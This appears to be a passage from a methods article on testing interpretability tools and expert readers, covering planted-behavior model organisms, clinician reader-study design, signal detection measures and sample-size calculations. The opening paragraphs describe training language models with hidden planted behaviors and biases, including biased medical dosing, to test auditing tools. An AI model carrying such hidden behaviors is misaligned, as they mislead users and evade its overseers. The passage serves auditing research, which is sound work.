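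Szablewski and colleagues kept the task the same and changed how they planted the behavior. They trained small language models to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favor Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1 percent of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8 percent for models in which the team had worked the behavior into a regular stage of training, and 16.3 percent for models that had learned it by imitating another trained model's answers. SAEs gave so little useful information that the team left them out of the main comparison.

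So the method of planting a rule can matter a great deal, but more natural training does not always make a model harder to read, because poor planting can also hide the rule. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that Pando's training had damaged its models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, the ones that recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity directly into words.

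This weakens the usual reply to the objection. *Pando* argues that failures are informative even if planted rules are unrealistically easy to find, since a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to solve a hard one. That holds when the planted version is easier, but a damaged model may not be easier to interpret. The argument also doesn't apply to successes. A better response is to plant the same behavior in several ways and report results for each, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. A tool or reader that succeeds with all of them is less likely to depend on a side effect of one training method.

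### Planting a feature among real ones

None of these studies asked subject experts to read a planted feature, but a tester could include a few planted features in a test like the one with Doctolib's clinicians. For example, the tester could retrain a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays after adding a small mark to the corner of most training images that show pneumonia and few of the others. Adding the mark to new X-rays would then show whether the model relies on it, as in the 2022 study of cues.

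The tester then trains an SAE on the model's activity and looks for a feature that becomes active when the mark is added to an otherwise unchanged X-ray. The feature should stay inactive on X-rays that show pneumonia without the mark, and removing the feature should weaken the mark's effect on the diagnosis. The SAE may have no such feature, because it could spread the mark over several features or miss it. The tester then has to try another mark or train the model differently before involving any experts.

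The planted feature gets its label from the same procedure as the others. Since most of its strongest examples show pneumonia, the label may well be "pneumonia", which the tester knows to be wrong. If the label correctly names the mark, the tester can still give some radiologists the false label and others the true one. Radiologists see the feature among ordinary ones, say what they think it responds to, and predict its activity on new X-rays, including some that show pneumonia without the mark and some that show healthy lungs with it.

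If radiologists accept the false label, their approval of the other labels is poor evidence against this type of mistake. Rejecting it is encouraging, but a shortcut from ordinary training could be less visible than a mark in the corner. The tester also has to count how often they reject correct labels, because a warning about false ones could make them suspicious of all labels. In the 2022 study, people who saw only predictions gave the normal model a median rating of 4 if they did not know about the cues and 3 if they did.

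A mark in the corner has no medical meaning, so a radiologist who notices it will probably see the problem. Wang and colleagues planted faults that are harder to recognize. They trained language models to favor rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they measured how often a model chose the biased answer when the patient had the characteristic in question and when the case description omitted it. If the bias was planted well, the first rate should be high and the second low.

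To limit the damage from training, they mixed the biased model's parameters with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_biased

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers at about three in four. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count as planted. Moving the model toward the original also restored most of the medical knowledge it had lost.

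An AI agent searched for these biases with several tools, including SAE features whose labels came from clinical notes. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Clinicians might differ in which biases they find most often. Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, so a rheumatologist who read that a feature links the two could take it for sound medical knowledge, while someone with no medical training might ask why the patient's sex matters so much. A test that includes both a medically plausible bias like this and a meaningless mark could show whether expertise helps people spot the mark but makes them more likely to miss the bias.

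## How should a test with experts be designed?

Planted features show whether experts notice a wrong label, but most features in a test have to be ordinary ones, and the result for those depends on how the tester chooses the features, the inputs and the number of experts. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether cardiologists can interpret the features of a model for heart MRI scans. One feature is labeled "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", a mostly inherited disease that makes the heart muscle too thick. High blood pressure can also thicken the muscle, so the feature may respond only to the disease or to any thick heart wall.

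The example is invented, but the materials for such a test exist. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a model of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and used a language model to label the features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) did something similar for CT and MRI images.

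Medicine also has an established format for comparing how well doctors read scans with and without help. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives the US regulator's advice for testing software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. Much of it applies to feature labels, which are simpler to test in one way because a computer can measure a feature's activity exactly, whereas in the FDA's tests someone has to establish which patients really have the disease.

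### Fixing the claim and the features in advance

The FDA recommends writing down the hypothesis, measure of success, sample size and statistical analysis before the study starts. For the heart-scan model, the hypothesis could be that cardiologists predict a feature's activity more accurately from its label than from example scans. This hypothesis covers only which scans activate the feature, so a claim about the feature's effect on the model's diagnoses needs a separate question and score.

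The tester also has to define "active". Duan and colleagues' model divides each ECG into 1,200 short pieces, and on average 128 of the 8,192 features are active on each piece, so the average feature is active on about 19 pieces per recording (1,200 × 128 / 8,192). If one active piece were enough for a feature to count as active on a recording, many features might count as active on almost every patient, and a cardiologist could score well by always answering "yes". A model that divides scans into patches has the same problem. The tester could set a minimum level of activity, or ask about one marked region instead of the whole scan.

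The tested features should be a random sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* labeled only the 100 features that scored highest on a measure of whether a feature responds to a single thing, and Bouchacourt and Brison's clinicians also saw features from the top of a ranking. Some exclusions are reasonable. Duan and colleagues left out features that were never active, rarely active or active almost all the time, since nobody could test their labels fairly. But the tester should report how many features each exclusion rule removed. If cardiologists can read 80 percent of the tested features, and the rules removed half of all features, the test has shown that they can read about 40 percent of the SAE's features.

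Interpretations can score poorly when they are sampled at random. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested labels for 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image models. Crowd workers marked the images that fitted each label, and the team compared their answers with the neurons' activity. The best of five labeling methods had an average correlation of only 0.19. Labels for SAE features would probably score higher than labels for single neurons.

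### What each cardiologist sees

For each feature, a cardiologist goes through the same steps:

1. Look at the test scans without any information about the feature, note the main clinical findings, and guess which scans activate it.
2. Receive the feature's label, a label from another feature, or a set of example scans, and predict again.
3. Predict what happens to the model's diagnosis when the feature is removed.
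4. Describe in a few words what the feature seems to respond to.

If half the scans activate the feature, the experts' guesses in the first step should be right about half the time. A clearly higher score means that the scans reveal the answer, perhaps because the active ones look more dramatic. The experts also record their clinical findings before a label can influence them, so the tester can later distinguish misread scans from misleading labels.

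Even people who understand a label make mistakes when they apply it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowd workers misjudged about 13 percent of images for simple labels such as "lizard". Cardiologists should make fewer mistakes with medical labels, and the findings from the first step would show how many they make.

The second step has three versions because each comparison answers a different question. In the swapped version, cardiologists get a label that sounds just as medical but belongs to another feature. If they score as well with "enlarged left atrium" as with "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", they have learned nothing about this feature from the true label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* used a related check that compared each label with four others drawn at random from other features. The true label beats a random one fairly easily,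 so some swapped labels should come from features with a similar meaning, such as "high blood pressure" for the thick-wall feature. The test also needs scans that fit the swapped label, or cardiologists who received it would answer "inactive" almost every time.

In a tougher comparison, cardiologists see several scans that activate the feature and several that don't, without any words. If they predict as well from these as from the label, the label may still save them time, but it adds nothing to what they could see for themselves.

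Practice could improve the second round of predictions, as it may have in Hase and Bansal's study, but it should help equally with all three versions. A cardiologist should see each feature in only one version, since the true label would be hard to forget. (If doctors have to read the same scans again in a separate session, the FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks.) The tester can rotate the versions across three groups of cardiologists:

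| | First set of features | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | True label | Swapped label | Example scans |
| Group B | Example scans | True label | Swapped label |
| Group C | Swapped label | Example scans | True label |

The tester should tell all cardiologists at the start that some labels may be wrong, so they will be equally suspicious of true and swapped labels. The tester can mix in a few planted features without identifying them.

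For each scan, the cardiologist first answers "active" or "inactive" and then rates their confidence. One of the ratings is "cannot tell", which means the answer was a guess. The guess still counts, so nobody can raise their score by skipping difficult scans. The share of "cannot tell" ratings also helps distinguish unclear labels, which should produce many of them, from misleading labels, which should produce confident mistakes.

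For the removal question, experts could predict which falls more, the model's score for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or its score for heart failure, with "no noticeable change" as a third option. Such questions can have clear answers in a heart model. When Duan and colleagues removed features associated with a particular diagnosis, the model's outputs changed selectively.

### Choosing the scans and correcting for the choice

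Few scans picked at random would activate the feature, so the test should include extra scans with strong, medium and weak activity. It should also include extra near misses, on which the feature is inactive although the label seems to fit. For "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", good candidates for near misses are hearts with walls thickened by high blood pressure or by amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the muscle. If the feature is active on these hearts too, a cardiologist who trusts the label will wrongly predict that it is inactive. The feature's activity on these hearts therefore helps show whether it responds to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or to thick heart walls in general. The tester should pick candidates by diagnosis and then measure the activity, because picking them by activity would hide one of the two possible results.

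This selection makes the test efficient but changes the measured error rates, so the tester has to weight the answers. A scan that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one-tenth as much. Oikarinen and colleagues used this method, called importance sampling, to test neuron labels on the full range of images, not just those that activated the neuron most. They chose images more often if the neuron was strongly active or if an automatic image model predicted that the label fit. They needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling would for the same precision.

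Suppose the cardiologists' results for the thick-wall feature look like this:

| Type of scan | Share of its group in the test | Share of its group in ordinary use | Predicted "active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, strongly | 50% | 20% | 95% |
| Active, weakly | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Inactive, near miss | 50% | 3% | 40% |
| Inactive, other | 50% | 97% | 1% |

In the test, the cardiologists find 77.5 percent of the active scans and raise false alarms on 20.5 percent of the inactive ones. Weighted by the shares from ordinary use, these rates become 67 percent (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60) and 2.2 percent (0.03 × 40 + 0.97 × 1). If the feature is active on 1 percent of ordinary scans, about 24 percent of the cardiologists' "active" predictions would be correct. The unweighted rates would give an estimate below 4 percent.

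The summary score matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 scores to see whether they drop when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, including ordinary correlation and F1, which combines the hit rate with precision:

F1 = 2 · precision · hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

AUROC, one of the scores used for Doctolib's clinicians, fell noticeably for only 59 percent of units when the label became too broad. Balanced accuracy, the usual score in automated tests, fell for 54 percent. Rank correlation, which Duan and colleagues used to check their labels, failed in both directions. When half the inputs were drawn from those that activated the unit most, even ordinary correlation missed many labels that were too broad. So a good score can't replace the weighting.

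### Separating skill from caution

Two cardiologists can understand a label equally well and still give different answers if one says "active" on weak evidence and the other requires strong evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the same problem in radiology. In 1949, the president of a radiological society reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an X-ray abnormal.

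Sensitivity is the share of active scans that the cardiologist calls active, or the hit rate. Specificity is the share of inactive scans that the cardiologist calls inactive, so it equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate. D-prime combines the two into a measure of how well someone tells active from inactive scans, whatever their caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84.1%) is 1. A d′ of 0 means someone cannot tell active from inactive scans at all. The first row of the table uses Stanislaw and Todorov's example, and the other rows are invented.

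| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Correct in a balanced test | Correct "active" predictions if 1% of scans are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to say "active" | 93.3% | 69.1% | 2.00 | 81.2% | 3% |
| Balanced | 84.1% | 84.1% | 2.00 | 84.1% | 5% |
| Cautious | 69.1% | 93.3% | 2.00 | 81.2% | 9% |
| Balanced, slightly less skilled | 82.5% | 82.5% | 1.87 | 82.5% | 5% |

The least skilled reader gets more answers right than two of the others because leaning toward one answer lowers accuracy in a balanced test. If true labels make cardiologists more willing to say "active" than example scans do, comparing accuracy alone could be misleading in the same way. The last column shows that readers' caution still matters in practice, so the tester should report sensitivity and specificity next to d′.

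D-prime is independent of caution only if the evidence for active and inactive scans follows two normal curves of equal width. Equal width is often doubtful, but the tester can check it with the confidence ratings. D-prime is also infinite when someone has no misses or no false alarms. The averaged answers of Bouchacourt and Brison's clinicians had 12 hits on 15 active scans and no false alarms on 15 inactive ones. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which gives rates of 12.5/16 and 0.5/16 and a d′ of about 2.6. With only 15 scans of each kind, this value depends heavily on the correction.

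### How many experts?

The size of the test depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose that cardiologists are right 60 percent of the time with example scans, and the hospital would use labels if they raised this to 68 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive when there is none. For two separate groups, the number of independent answers per group is

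n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.68, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The result is about 561.

Answers from the same cardiologist are not independent, since someone who is good at the task will be right more often throughout. If the correlation between one person's answers is ρ and everyone gives m answers, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 answers each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45. Each group then needs about 1,375 answers, which requires 46 cardiologists per group, or 92 in total.

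Existing tests are far smaller. A test with five experts per group would give 150 answers per group, equivalent to about 61 independent ones, and could reliably detect only a rise of about 22 points, from 60 to 82 percent. *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (2025) tested explanations of ECG diagnoses with two physicians. It sensibly showed them both cases in which the explanations supported the right diagnosis and cases in which the explanations could mislead. But with only two people, it is hard to separate the effect of the explanations from the physicians' individual habits.

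Comparing true labels with swapped ones takes fewer answers because the difference should be larger. If cardiologists were right 50 percent of the time with swapped labels and 75 percent with true ones, 55 independent answers per group would be enough. With the same correlation between answers, each group would need about 135, which five experts could provide. A small test can therefore show that labels carry some information, but not that they are better than example scans.

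The rotation of versions reduces the numbers because each cardiologist serves as their own comparison. A very skilled cardiologist raises the score for both labels and example scans, so the difference between the two hardly changes. If skill has the same effect in both versions, the number of cardiologists is

experts = 561 · (1 − ρ) / answers per version

With 15 answers per version, or 30 in total, the test needs 36 cardiologists instead of 92. With 60 answers per version, it needs nine. The reduction is smaller if some cardiologists benefit from labels much more than others. If only half of the correlation carried over from one version to the other, the test with 30 answers each would need about 50 cardiologists instead of 36. All these formulas somewhat underestimate the number needed when groups are very small.

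### How many features?

The features in the test are a sample, just as the cardiologists are. The hospital wants to know about thousands of other features, and labels will help much more with some than with others, so adding cardiologists cannot make up for testing too few features. Nine cardiologists could be enough if the hospital cared only about the features in the test.

Suppose the benefit of a label varies between features with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, around an average of 8. With 30 features, the average benefit would have a standard error of at least 3.7 points (20/√30), even if every cardiologist in the world took part. The test could then reliably detect only an average benefit of about 10 points or more. To detect 8 points, it needs at least 49 features:

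features ≥ (2.8 · 20 / 8)² = 49

That minimum assumes unlimited answers. With 50 features, the test would need about 28,000 answers per version, but with 100 features it would need only about 1,050. Adding features takes little work because the labels already exist and the computer measures the activity, while collecting more answers takes experts' time.

The test needs 27 cardiologists to collect 1,050 answers for each of the three versions, if each person gives 120 answers. Each cardiologist could judge four scans for each of 30 features, which takes two hours at a minute per scan, plus time for the other steps. About eight cardiologists would judge each feature, so each feature would get about 11 answers per version. That is too few to rank individual features, but the tester should still publish the results for every feature, because an average of 68 percent could come from labels that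 all help a little or from a few excellent labels among many useless ones.

Psychologists, who often test a sample of people on a sample of words or pictures, have similar rules of thumb. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people and 40 items. This figure is only a rough guide for tests with yes-or-no answers, which have different statistics.

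The analysis has to allow for variation among cardiologists and among features at once. A mixed-effects model does this by estimating both and including them in the uncertainty of the result. A common shortcut is to run one analysis that averages over features and another that averages over people, and to accept a result if both are significant. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that separate analyses like these do not keep the rate of false positives at its intended level. A small pilot can provide first estimates of both kinds of variation. It should also measure how similar one cardiologist's answers about the same feature are, because a misunderstood label can cause four mistakes in a row. The calculations above leave out this similarity, so the real test may need more cardiologists.

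### Dropping hopeless versions first

Before recruiting 27 cardiologists, the researcher can check whether the information they will see contains the answer. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this called SimEvals. The researcher creates many questions, each with the information a participant would see and the right answer, then trains an algorithm on some of the questions and tests it on the rest. Unlike an LLM simulator, the algorithm starts with no knowledge of the subject. If it can't find the answer after training on hundreds of examples, people probably can't either.

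Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with people on three tasks. The first was Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test with tabular data. In the second, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if one variable increased. In the third, they judged whether a model had learned from data with badly filled-in missing values, one of the faults that Kaur and colleagues studied. For the last two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowd workers for each kind of information.

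| Task | Information | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Does the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | Separate curve for each variable | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Find faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Separate curve for each variable | 100% | 64.4% |
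| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm's results matched people's on the large differences between explanations but not on the small ones. In the second task, LIME was the only explanation that clearly helped the algorithm and the only one that people did better than guessing with. The algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, while people did slightly worse, although neither difference means much. People also scored far below the algorithm throughout. In the third task, LIME contained enough information for the algorithm to reach 75.9 percent, but people who saw it did no better than guessing. A low score from the algorithm is therefore a good reason to drop a version, but a high score shows only that the explanation contains the information.

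The second task also shows how to stop the algorithm from memorizing answers. If every question had been about the same model, the algorithm could have learned where that model's output rises and ignored the explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each of 10,000 questions. For heart scans, the equivalent is to train the algorithm on one set of features and test it on others.

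SimEvals could help the hospital decide how many example scans to show. In the third task, the algorithm's accuracy with SHAP was 63.2 percent when it received one person's data at a time, 84 percent with ten people and 99.8 percent with 100. Chen and colleagues used this result to design the human test, in which each chart combined data from 1,000 people. The hospital could test the algorithm with different numbers of scans and drop any version in which it does little better than guessing.

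The method is less suitable for the written labels. An algorithm without medical knowledge would have to learn what "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy" means from the training questions alone, so it could fail with a label that any cardiologist understands. A medical language model is a better first check for these labels.
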